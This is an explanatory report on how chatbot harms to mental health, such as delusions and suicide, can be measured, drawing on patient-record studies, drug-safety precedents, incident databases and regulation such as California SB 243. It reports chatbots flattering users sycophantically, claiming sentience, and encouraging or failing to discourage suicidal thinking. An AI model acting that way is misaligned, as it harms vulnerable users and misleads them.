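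The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so finding delusions in all 19 people is not evidence that the chatbot caused them. Conversations ran longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient or when it and the user exchanged romantic messages, but the paper acknowledges that such messages could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. Without logs from people who stayed well, nobody can tell whether 80% sycophancy is unusually high.

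### Patient records

Health records depend less on who chooses to report harm, because researchers can search the notes of every patient in a hospital system. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The notes of 126 patients contained one of these words. For 38 patients, or 0.07% of all those searched, two researchers agreed that the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. These included 11 patients with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

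Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, describes these as 38 cases in which chatbot use caused harm. The Danish group made a weaker claim and stressed that nobody knows what would have happened to the patients without a chatbot. The 0.07% is also not the rate of harm among patients, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and so probably missed cases, and because some of the 38 might have become just as ill anyway.

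Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes about possible harm became more common over time, but this would happen even if chatbots were harmless, as more patients used them and more doctors asked about them. Østergaard still argues that enough is known to call chatbot use risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is reasonable as advice to patients, since doctors don't need proof of causation to recommend caution with something patients can easily use less.

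In October 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a similar study. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The Danish figure for delusions alone is close, at 0.020%. The Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases, and rarely judged that it had set off new ones.

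An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes two comparison groups: 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot, and 17 who had psychosis and had used AI without apparent harm. The first group shows that AI can become the subject of a delusion without any conversation, much as radio and television did for earlier patients.

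About 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without documented use. This could mean people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable to chatbots. But first-episode patients are often younger and may use chatbots more, and doctors may ask them more about recent events.

The Vanderbilt researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and link this to the model's sycophancy. Growth in use could explain the same pattern. Suppose ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users during the 17 months of the study before GPT-4o and 500 million during the 23 months after it, which roughly fits OpenAI's published totals. About 87% of all use would then fall in the later period. If the risk per user never changed, we would expect about 24 of the 28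 cases in that period, which matches the number observed.

None of these studies of records compares how often chatbot users and similar non-users develop psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic chatbot use is correlated with mental health symptoms. As with the link between heavy use and emotional dependence, the correlation doesn't show which came first.

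### Randomized trials and prevented harm

A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues used one to show that flattery can change what people intend to do after an argument. In a four-week trial published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT with different kinds of voice or text and different topics. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent at the end. But the researchers hadn't randomized the amount of use, so lonely people may just have chatted more.

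Trials of this size can't measure rare harm. A trial would need more than 18 million people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicide over a year. It would need about 260,000 in each to detect even a doubling.

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for therapy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a randomized trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a generative AI chatbot than on a waiting list. This shows that a chatbot can cause improvement, but part of the benefit may come from attention or the expectation of help, which a waiting list doesn't control for. A therapy chatbot also may not resemble ChatGPT. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* describes possible benefits from the therapy chatbots Woebot and Wysa, but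 calls the evidence preliminary.

For general chatbots, the evidence of benefit is weaker. In the Danish records, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or relieving loneliness. Reiter describes a study in which 100 real patients used a Google medical chatbot before an appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected minor errors. With only 100 patients, the true rate of sessions that need stopping could still be as high as 3%, and the study had no comparison group to show whether patients did better.

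Prevented deaths matter for the observed-against-expected comparison because they cancel out deaths that the chatbot caused:

observed deaths − expected deaths = deaths caused − deaths prevented

If a chatbot causes 3,000 suicides a year and prevents 3,000 others, the company could accurately report that its product had no effect on the total, although 3,000 people died because of it. The company would still have a strong reason to fix the replies that contributed to those deaths, since that might prevent many of them without losing the benefit.

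Prevented deaths are also harder to find than deaths the chatbot caused. A family can save the chat log of someone who died and take it to a court or a newspaper, but someone who decided against suicide after a conversation may never mention it. Collecting only reports of harm therefore exaggerates the net harm, while relying on user testimonials exaggerates the benefit.

### Studies that could settle more

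One way to deal with differences between people is to compare each person's own exposed and unexposed periods. Suppose 200 people went to hospital with psychosis during the same year, and each of them had used a chatbot heavily for eight of the 52 weeks. If heavy use made no difference, we would expect about 31 of the 200 admissions to fall in those weeks. If 50 did, the rate of admission during heavy use would be

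(50/8) / (150/44) ≈ 1.8

times the rate at other times. Genes, childhood and sex can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both periods.

Comparing periods of heavier and lighter chatbot use in the same person can mislead, because mental state changes from week to week. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep less and chat through the night, so hospital admissions would follow heavy use even if the chatbot made nothing worse. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying changes in exposure that users didn't choose, such as an outage or a new model. The comparison is also awkward for suicide, because a death leaves no later period to compare.

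The length of the exposed period also affects the result. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study of a vaccine against a respiratory virus, counted most illnesses for 28 days after vaccination, but seizures for only about a week because they tend to come on quickly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests that harm from chatbots develops over days or weeks. If the risk doubled for four weeks but researchers counted cases for twelve, they would find an average increase of only a third.

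Staggered model releases would give a cleaner comparison. A company could give a new model to one random group of accounts several weeks before another, then compare how many people in each group fell ill. With 100 million people in each group and the background rate for psychosis above, about 6,100 people in each would develop it within 12 weeks anyway. A difference of more than about 220 cases, or 3.5%, would be unlikely to arise by chance.

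A study of a staggered release has to last long enough to detect additional deaths. If the flattering version of GPT-4o reached 500 million people for four days, about 490 of them would have died by suicide in that time anyway. Even with perfect records, the update would have had to cause more than 40 additional deaths to stand out from chance. Staggered releases also compare one model with another, so they can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. And a company shouldn't keep giving people a model it already believes to be harmful just to finish the comparison.

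The main obstacle is that chatbot companies don't know which users went to hospital or died, and health services don't know who used which model. Linking their records would require users' consent or a legal basis, and an independent body could do it without showing the company any medical records. If only 1% of users in the staggered release had linked records, each group would have about 61 expected cases, and a difference between groups would have to be at least about 35% to be distinguishable from chance.

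Linked records would also let researchers compare users with non-users, although the two groups would differ in ways the records don't capture. Researchers can check for this by including an outcome that chatbots can't plausibly cause, such as appendicitis. If users seem to have more appendicitis than non-users, the comparison is flawed.

### One death and a whole population

Unlike population studies, lawsuits concern whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI denies responsibility and says he showed risk factors for suicide long before he started using it. Earlier risk factors make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed, because a bad reply may be most dangerous to someone already at risk. A court can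 examine what he wrote, what ChatGPT replied, what happened next and what else was going on in his life.

Population data provide only an average. Write RR for the suicide rate among users divided by the rate that the same people would have had without the chatbot. If the chatbot only ever adds to risk, the share of users' suicides that would not have happened without it is

(RR − 1) / RR

A small average increase in risk can mean many additional deaths, even if it is too small to show that the chatbot caused any particular one. If using the chatbot multiplies the risk of suicide by 1.1 (RR = 1.1), about 9% of suicides among users are due to it. Someone who knew only that a person had used the chatbot and died by suicide would have little reason to blame the chatbot for that death. But if 107,000 users would have died by suicide anyway, the same RR means nearly 11,000 additional deaths.

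A court might conclude from a chat log that a chatbot caused a death, even if the chatbot prevents more suicides than it causes. A hundred such verdicts would establish that it had caused at least a hundred deaths, but not how many others it had caused or how many it had prevented.

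## What drug safety monitoring offers as a precedent

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, is the closest precedent for monitoring chatbots after release. Drug regulators have struggled for decades with the same problem of deciding whether a medicine is harming people when they can't see most of those who take it and some would have fallen ill anyway.

### Why a medicine needs watching after approval

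A drug trial before approval usually includes a few thousand people at most, according to *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues, 2026). Trials also often leave out children, pregnant women, old people and anyone taking several medicines at once.

Suppose a medicine seriously harms one in 10,000 people, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. There is a 74% chance that none of them will be harmed. By the rule of three, zero cases would rule out only rates above one in 1,000. If ten million people take the medicine after approval, it will harm about 1,000 of them.

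European medicine labels use fixed terms for how common a side effect is. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) defines them as follows.

| Term | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

On this scale, the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent would count as uncommon, and the 0.07% who show possible signs of psychosis or mania would count as rare. OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare".

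However, signs of distress in a given week are not side effects. The time periods also differ, since a drug label may cover reactions over months of treatment. Even label frequencies can include some illness unrelated to the drug. The EMA's model wording for cancer medicines warns that some events counted in trials may have other causes, such as the disease itself.

Frequency words like "rare" are also easy to misunderstand. Vanderbilt Health describes a study in which researchers put patients' questions to four chatbots. On average, the chatbots took "rare" to mean a side effect that affects up to 4% of people, which is 40 times the upper limit for "rare" on the European scale.

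### How a report becomes a decision

Drug safety monitoring has four stages:

1. A doctor, patient or manufacturer sends in a spontaneous report of an adverse event, which is anything harmful that happened after someone used the product, whatever the cause.
2. Analysts search the reports for a safety signal, such as an illness that appears unexpectedly often with one product.
3. Researchers assess the signal with studies that have a proper comparison group.
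4. The regulator or manufacturer adds a warning, restricts the product, withdraws it or decides that no change is needed.

RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, went through all four stages in little more than a year. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children, and the vaccine prevented 70% to 90% of severe cases in trials, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. A few vaccinated infants in the trials developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. There were too few cases to be statistically significant, but health authorities recommended watching for the condition after the US approved the vaccine in 1998.

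In the ten months to July 7, 1999, the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given a rotavirus vaccine, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Twelve of the 15 had fallen ill within a week of a dose. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives a background rate of 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so between 5 and 16 would have developed intussusception within a week of a dose by chance alone. The 12 reported cases fell within that range, but doctors had probably reported only some of the cases.

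On July 15, CDC (1999) recommended postponing use of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, until at least November while it gathered more data. It later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, per 10,000 infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

CDC was right to pause before it had proof, because a pause is easy to reverse and waiting would have exposed more infants to a possible risk. The same reasoning supports restoring an earlier chatbot model while a company investigates a signal, if the earlier model is safe.

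Permanent withdrawal was a harder decision. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* notes that the withdrawal delayed efforts to control rotavirus around the world. If rotavirus kills one child in 300 in a poor country and a vaccine prevents half of those deaths, vaccinating 10,000 children would save about 17 lives and cause one or two cases of intussusception. In a rich country, where few children die of rotavirus, the same risk could outweigh the benefit.

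Two replacement rotavirus vaccines each went through a trial with more than 60,000 infants, as *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* describes. If half the infants in such a trial got the vaccine, a risk of one in 10,000 would add only about three cases of intussusception, so even these trials were barely large enough to detect it. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that monitoring after approval found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants in some countries. Health authorities kept using both vaccines.

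### Comparing reports when nobody knows the number of users

A reporting system collects cases but not the number of people who used each product, so analysts can't calculate how often a harm occurs. Instead, they compare the mix of problems reported for each product. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of one product's reports that mention a given problem, divided by the same share for other products. The numbers below are invented.

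| | Reports mentioning delusions | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 3,000 | 2% |

PRR = (40/400) / (60/3,000) = 5

Delusions therefore make up five times as large a share of this chatbot's reports. The 95% interval is

exp[ln(5) ± 1.96 × √(1/40 − 1/400 + 1/60 − 1/3,000)]

or about 3.4 to 7.4. Analysts often investigate further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports and the difference passes a statistical test.

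Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, call such cutoffs ad hoc and recommend estimating both the strength of a signal and its uncertainty. Two signals can have the same estimated strength of 1.5, but one can have an interval of 1.05 to 4.95 and the other 1.45 to 1.65. They also swap the product and the problem in the PRR formula, which would give 3.7 for the invented reports. Anyone publishing a ratio should therefore state how they calculated it.

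A PRR of 5 doesn't mean that this chatbot's users are five times as likely to become delusional. Suppose it has 100 million users and the other chatbots have 100 million between them. Its users sent 40 reports of delusions and the others' users sent 60, so it had fewer of these reports per user. Its PRR is high only because its users sent far fewer reports about everything else.

The ratio can also miss a harm that all chatbots share. If every chatbot flatters its users and this causes delusions equally often, each chatbot's PRR will be about 1. Drug analysts can compare a medicine with thousands of unrelated ones, but there are few major chatbots, and ChatGPT dominates the reports. Of 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project, 126 involved ChatGPT. A reporting system for chatbots would need reports on other products, such as social media or video games, for a useful comparison.

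### Missing reports and publicity

Most side effects never reach a reporting system. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects researchers found with those reported. According to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median share missing from the reports was 94%, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

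Even life-threatening drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, of which only 4% were in the national reporting system.

If 94% of cases go unreported, the 40 reports of delusions in the example represent about 670 cases. They represent about 220 if the share is 82%, and 2,000 if it is 98%. The uncertainty is even greater for chatbots because nobody has measured the share that goes unreported. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that governments don't require chatbot incident reports and that most people haven't heard of the databases that accept them.

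Underreporting doesn't change the PRR if every kind of report about every product is equally likely to be missing. But publicity changes which cases people report. Suppose a newspaper story about the chatbot in the example prompts 60 more of its users to report delusions they already had. The chatbot now has 100 reports of delusions out of 460, and its PRR rises from 5 to about 11 even though nobody else has fallen ill.

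This happened with RotaShield. VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception when CDC acted, and by the end of 1999 it had 112 reports of cases that began before August 15. A few of those infants may have fallen ill after July 7, but most of the increase probably came from late reports of earlier cases, so it would have been a serious mistake to read it as a rise in illness. The later reports were still useful, since doctors or medical records confirmed 98 of the 112 cases.

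### Rofecoxib and the limits of case reports

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, harmed far more people than RotaShield did, but the harm was harder to see. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 people published in 2000, 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no placebo group.

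A placebo-controlled trial provided clearer evidence in 2004. Among about 2,600 people, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 people, a difference of about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

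RotaShield raised the risk of a rare illness more than thirtyfold three to seven days after the first dose. By the formula (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the vaccine caused about 97% of the cases in those days, so a doctor who saw one had good reason to suspect the vaccine. Rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common among older people anyway. The drug caused only about half of the cases among its users, and a doctor could not tell from an individual case whether the drug was responsible.

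Chatbots may be more like rofecoxib, because many users would die by suicide or develop psychosis even without chatbots. Spontaneous reports could reveal an unusual new pattern, such as people receiving the same delusional "mission" from one model, but would be very unlikely to reveal a modest rise in suicide.

### The antidepressant warning

A warning can also change people's behavior in ways that do harm. In 2004, the FDA combined 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those taking a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. That October, the FDA ordered manufacturers to add its strongest type of warning, which is printed in a black box on the label.

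Antidepressant use among young people then fell. In 2014, Christine Lu and colleagues estimated from the data of 11 US health plans that teenagers' use was about 31% below the earlier trend by the second year after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22%, but suicides did not change detectably. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other data showed no increase in attempts.

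Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that youth suicide in the United States rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. This is weak evidence that the black-box warning did harm, because the warning came late in 2004, although the FDA had issued milder advisories from October 2003. In a 2024 review, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and been followed by more suicides. The fall in treatment is well supported, but whether it caused deaths is still disputed because other things also changed during those years.

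A prominent warning about chatbots and psychosis could similarly protect some people and drive away others who were getting useful support. Before issuing one, a regulator should choose which outcomes to track, such as medical visits for self-harm and calls to helplines, and record them for long enough to establish the trend before the warning. The trials the FDA analyzed measured suicidal thoughts and behavior because suicide was too rare to study. Chatbot companies rely on similar signs, and a change in them doesn't prove that the number of deaths has changed.

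### How far the analogy holds

Chatbot companies have better information about exposure than drug regulators do. Bangard and colleagues note that reports about medicines often omit when patients took each drug or what else they were taking. A chatbot company can record every message, when it was sent and which model replied. It also knows how many people use the product, which gives it the denominator that drug reporting systems lack.

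But the company rarely learns what happened to the user. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* argues that psychological harm can't be monitored directly from conversations, because it may develop over many of them and depend on the user's circumstances. Its detectors identify risky chatbot behavior instead, much as doctors monitor blood pressure to prevent strokes. Both approaches work only if reducing the measured risk also reduces the harm. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) adds that companies seldom monitor psychological outcomes other than acute crises such as suicide.

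Spontaneous reports could supply some of the missing outcomes. If a reporting form asked for permission to examine the person's account, investigators could read what the chatbot wrote before the harm. Such a report could be much more informative than a typical report about a medicine, but it still couldn't show how often such harm occurs.

Frequent model changes make reports harder to interpret. The RotaShield signal took ten months to emerge, while OpenAI's overly flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days. In its form for relatives, the Human Line Project asked which product the person had used and when, but not which model. Only 86 of the 185 accounts included a usable date for when the harm began. Morrin and colleagues also note that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in April 2025, the same month as the flattering update. If an account gives only "ChatGPT, spring 2025", investigators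 can't tell which of the two changes, if either, contributed to the harm.

Vaccine reporting forms have a field for the batch number, and a company could similarly attach the model version to a chatbot report automatically. One version number may not be enough for harms that develop slowly. In the accounts that stated how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months, long enough to have used several models. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* argues that adverse-event reporting has to be adapted to systems that change continuously and whose behavior depends on the dialogue.

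A chatbot also has no prescriber. A doctor can check a patient's history before prescribing a medicine and may notice when something goes wrong. With a chatbot, the person most likely to notice may be a relative. In the Human Line accounts, reports that the user had lost insight into their condition were 38 percentage points more common from relatives and others close to the user than from users themselves. People in a delusional episode may not recognize it, but the difference may also arise because relatives report more severe cases. A reporting system therefore has to accept reports from people other than the user.

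Chatbots also have no fixed dose. Graham and colleagues found that the risk of heart disease was higher at high doses of rofecoxib than at standard ones, which strengthened the case that the drug was responsible. Hours of chatbot use are weaker evidence, because becoming ill may lead someone to use a chatbot more. Drug safety monitoring is also weakest for the harms that most resemble those of chatbots. Harm from psychiatric medicines is often subjective, slow to appear and hard to separate from the illness, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026).

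Drug safety monitoring differs most from chatbot monitoring in who controls the data. Anyone can download reports from VAERS and from the FDA's database for medicines, and the World Health Organization publishes totals from a collection of more than 30 million reports (Mukhopadhyay and Markatou, 2025, *SurVigilance*). Outsiders have no comparable access to reports about chatbots or to the conversation logs behind those reports.

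Drug companies have sometimes misused their control over data. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of companies disguising the nature of reactions they reported to regulators. The published report of Merck's first large rofecoxib trial left out three heart attacks among people taking the drug. A duty to report is therefore much more useful if outsiders can check the underlying records.

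### Proposals and early attempts

In October 2025, an article in Psychiatric Times (2025) reported no known systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. Several groups have since called for it. MedCity News (2026) reports that the American Medical Association asked Congress in April to require safety monitoring and adverse-event reporting. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes a public register for reports from health professionals, users and families. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies share anonymized data on harm with researchers and health authorities, including worrying cases in which nobody reported harm. Those cases would help researchers find out which warning signs precede harm.

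*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, offers the most detailed design. After comparing 11 US reporting systems, it recommends requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone report less serious ones voluntarily. A broad duty could swamp the regulator with poor reports. If OpenAI had to report each of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, its reports would match the World Health Organization's 30 million, which go back to 1968, in about 25 weeks.

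The Human Line accounts suggest that deaths and hospital admissions are better candidates for mandatory reports than "AI psychosis". Two clinicians who independently coded each account agreed on every suicide and on whether the person was admitted to hospital in 89% of cases, but on whether the person had a new mental illness in only 74%. Adjusted for chance agreement, the scores were 1.00, 0.74 and 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, a company usually learns of a death or hospital admission only if someone tells it.

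Gailmard and colleagues also recommend legal protection to encourage reporting. In US aviation, pilots who report safety problems to a system run by NASA get some protection from penalties. A chatbot company that fears lawsuits might likewise report more if its reports couldn't be used against it. But if the protection also covered the chat logs, a bereaved family could lose the best evidence for its case. A narrower rule could protect only the report and leave the logs available to courts.

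Researchers also disagree about what to call the cases. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose adapting the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports about medicines and medical devices. They argue that recognizing AI-associated psychosis as a distinct condition could give researchers common criteria for counting it, but warn that this could turn a collection of anecdotes into an official illness too early. *Digital Adverse Events* prefers "digital adverse events" because "AI-induced psychosis" implies more about causation than the evidence supports. The broader term suits a reporting system better, since people can report an event before anyone knows its cause.

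The UK's Yellow Card scheme already accepts reports about digital mental health products that count as medical devices. *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), from the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, explains that stronger monitoring rules for medical devices took effect in June 2025. These rules don't cover products classed as wellbeing or lifestyle tools, and the Yellow Card scheme was not designed for general chatbots.

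Even products that the Yellow Card scheme covers can be hard to report. The Health Service Journal investigated AI systems that take notes during medical appointments and found that the Yellow Card website recognized only three of the 23 suppliers registered with the health service in England (summarized in Patient Safety Learning, 2026). The regulator added the other 20 after the journal asked about them. A consultant told the journal that people underuse the scheme, partly because they don't know about it and partly because reporting takes effort.

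Putting a report button inside the chatbot would remove some of that effort. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad explored this idea for mental health apps in *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, along with whether users would recognize harm. A button would probably increase reports sharply, so analysts would have to treat its introduction as a break in the data.

### Counting incidents in the news

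Without such a system, researchers often rely on databases of news stories. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. It logged coverage of the Danish patient records study as an incident and said that chatbot use had "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides" (OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026)). That goes well beyond what the Danish researchers claimed.

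Mengesha and colleagues searched this monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but most of the increase came from duplicates and general stories about the problem. With those removed, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

A second database, the AI Incident Database, had two matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The researchers' software estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, up from two in 2024. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Counting harm this way penalizes a company for publishing its figures and classes users in distress as victims of the chatbot.

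The framework Mengesha and colleagues propose tries to avoid such mistakes by estimating harm and exposure separately. It has four main categories:

| Category | People or conversations exposed | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Stable or rising | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Stable or falling |
| Concentrating | Falling | Stable or rising |
| Receding | Stable or falling | Falling |

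Mengesha and colleagues found no complete count of the relevant conversations, so they used OpenAI's 0.15% figure to estimate that exposure tripled between 2024 and 2025. On that estimate, harm per conversation would also have roughly tripled if measured by the 77 matches, but would not have changed if measured by the three individual cases. Neither result is reliable with so few cases.

The paper instead used its estimates of bad replies to classify the trend as "Mitigating". Its model gave that category a weight of 59%, with 10% for "Escalating" and 32% for unclassifiable. These weights assume the harm estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, which is too optimistic for figures based on OpenAI's hard tests.

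Unlike a raw count of incidents, the framework still makes its assumptions visible. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some harms are too private or diffuse for incident reports to measure, and give chatbots and self-harm as an example. For such harms, they recommend surveys and data from the companies.

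## Writing limits and reporting duties that a regulator can check

To hold a company to a safety standard, a regulator needs a rule it can check against the company's data. The rule can cap the rate or number of failures, require improvement over time, or weigh a product's harms against its benefits. Different kinds of rules can lead a regulator to opposite conclusions about the same two products.

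### Four kinds of standard

In an invented example, chatbot A has 1 billion conversations a week and fails in 1 of every 100,000, or 10,000 failures a week. Chatbot B has 1 million conversations a week and fails in 1 of every 1,000, or 1,000 failures a week. A year earlier, A failed in 1.05 of every 100,000 conversations and B in 2 of every 1,000.

| Standard | Example of a rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
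|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate | At most 1 failure in 10,000 conversations | Passes | Fails |
| Maximum count | At most 5,000 failures a week | Fails | Passes |
| Required improvement | A rate at least 20% lower than a year ago | Fails (5% lower) | Passes (50% lower) |
| Benefit-risk judgement | Benefits must outweigh harms | Depends on the benefits | Depends on the benefits |

A maximum failure rate penalizes B, whose conversations are a hundred times as likely to go wrong, but it doesn't limit total harm. If A doubled its traffic, it would have 20,000 failures a week and still pass. B could also pass without preventing any failures. If it added 9 million trivial conversations, perhaps by counting each long chat as several short ones, its 1,000 failures would be 1 in 10,000 conversations.

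A maximum count penalizes A for being popular. A could comply by turning away half its users, but if they moved to chatbots as unreliable as B, their 500 million conversations would produce 500,000 failures a week instead of 5,000. The limit also doesn't cover harm spread over many small companies. A hundred companies like B would each pass while together producing 100,000 failures. A could evade the limit by splitting into three products with about 3,300 failures each, and any company could evade it by looking for failures less carefully.

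A rule that requires improvement favors companies that start with high rates of bad replies. B passes even though its rate is still far higher than A's, and a company that expects such a rule has a reason to delay fixes until the measurements begin. The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measured its 65% to 80% reductions in bad replies against the version of GPT-5 it had released on August 15, 2025, about ten weeks before it published the figures. Against an older model, the reductions might have been larger or smaller.

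Improvement is also harder to verify in a safer product. A regulator would need about 350,000 correctly labeled random conversations from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in B's rate, and about 35 million from each year to do the same for A. Stratified sampling would reduce both numbers, but A's would still be much larger.

For a benefit-risk judgement, write N for the number of conversations, b for the average benefit of one, r for the failure rate and h for the harm of one failure. The product does more good than harm when

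N × (b − r × h) > 0

which is the same as

r < b/h

The number of conversations cancels out, so A passes if a failure is less than 100,000 times as bad as an average conversation is good, and B passes if a failure is less than 1,000 times as bad. The test therefore sets a maximum failure rate that is higher for more useful products. B could deserve a higher limit if, for example, its users had no other source of help.

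Drug regulators make similar judgements, but they usually have trials that measure the benefit. A chatbot company could inflate its estimate of b with testimonials or satisfaction ratings, which go up when a chatbot flatters its users. The test is also too easy for a very useful product. A could pass while ignoring a cheap fix that would prevent half of its failures, so a regulator should also ask which further improvements are worth their cost. The number of users does matter for that question, because halving the failure rate would prevent 5,000 failures a week at A and 500 at B.

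These comparisons change if the two chatbots have different kinds of users. Suppose failures happen only when a user is in crisis, and B is a companion app where 10% of conversations involve a crisis, compared with 0.1% at A. Then A has 1 million crisis conversations a week and B has 100,000, and both fail in 1% of them. B handles crises as well as A, but a limit on the failure rate across all conversations would penalize B for attracting people who need help.

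A limit on the failure rate in crisis conversations avoids this problem, and a company can't dilute that rate with conversations about recipes or computer code. It could still lower the rate by widening the definition of a crisis. If A also counted 4 million novelists and worried friends, all of whom got good replies, its failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.2%. The regulator therefore has to set the definition itself. A sensible rule would limit the failure rate in crisis conversations and use the number of people exposed to decide which companies need the closest supervision.

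### What the law requires now

Most of the main laws that apply to chatbots require companies to have a procedure, and a few require them to report numbers, but none sets a maximum rate or count of failures.

The most specific reporting duty is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers companion chatbots. The definition includes any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, so it may well include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

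From July 1, 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The office will publish the data. The report may include "only" these items, which excludes the number of users and the accuracy of the detector. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the report also excludes the results. The law doesn't specify whether the count covers California or the whole world.

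An earlier version of the bill, as amended in July 2025, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). It would also have required regular independent audits with public summaries. A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet objected that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The final law requires neither the two counts nor the audits.

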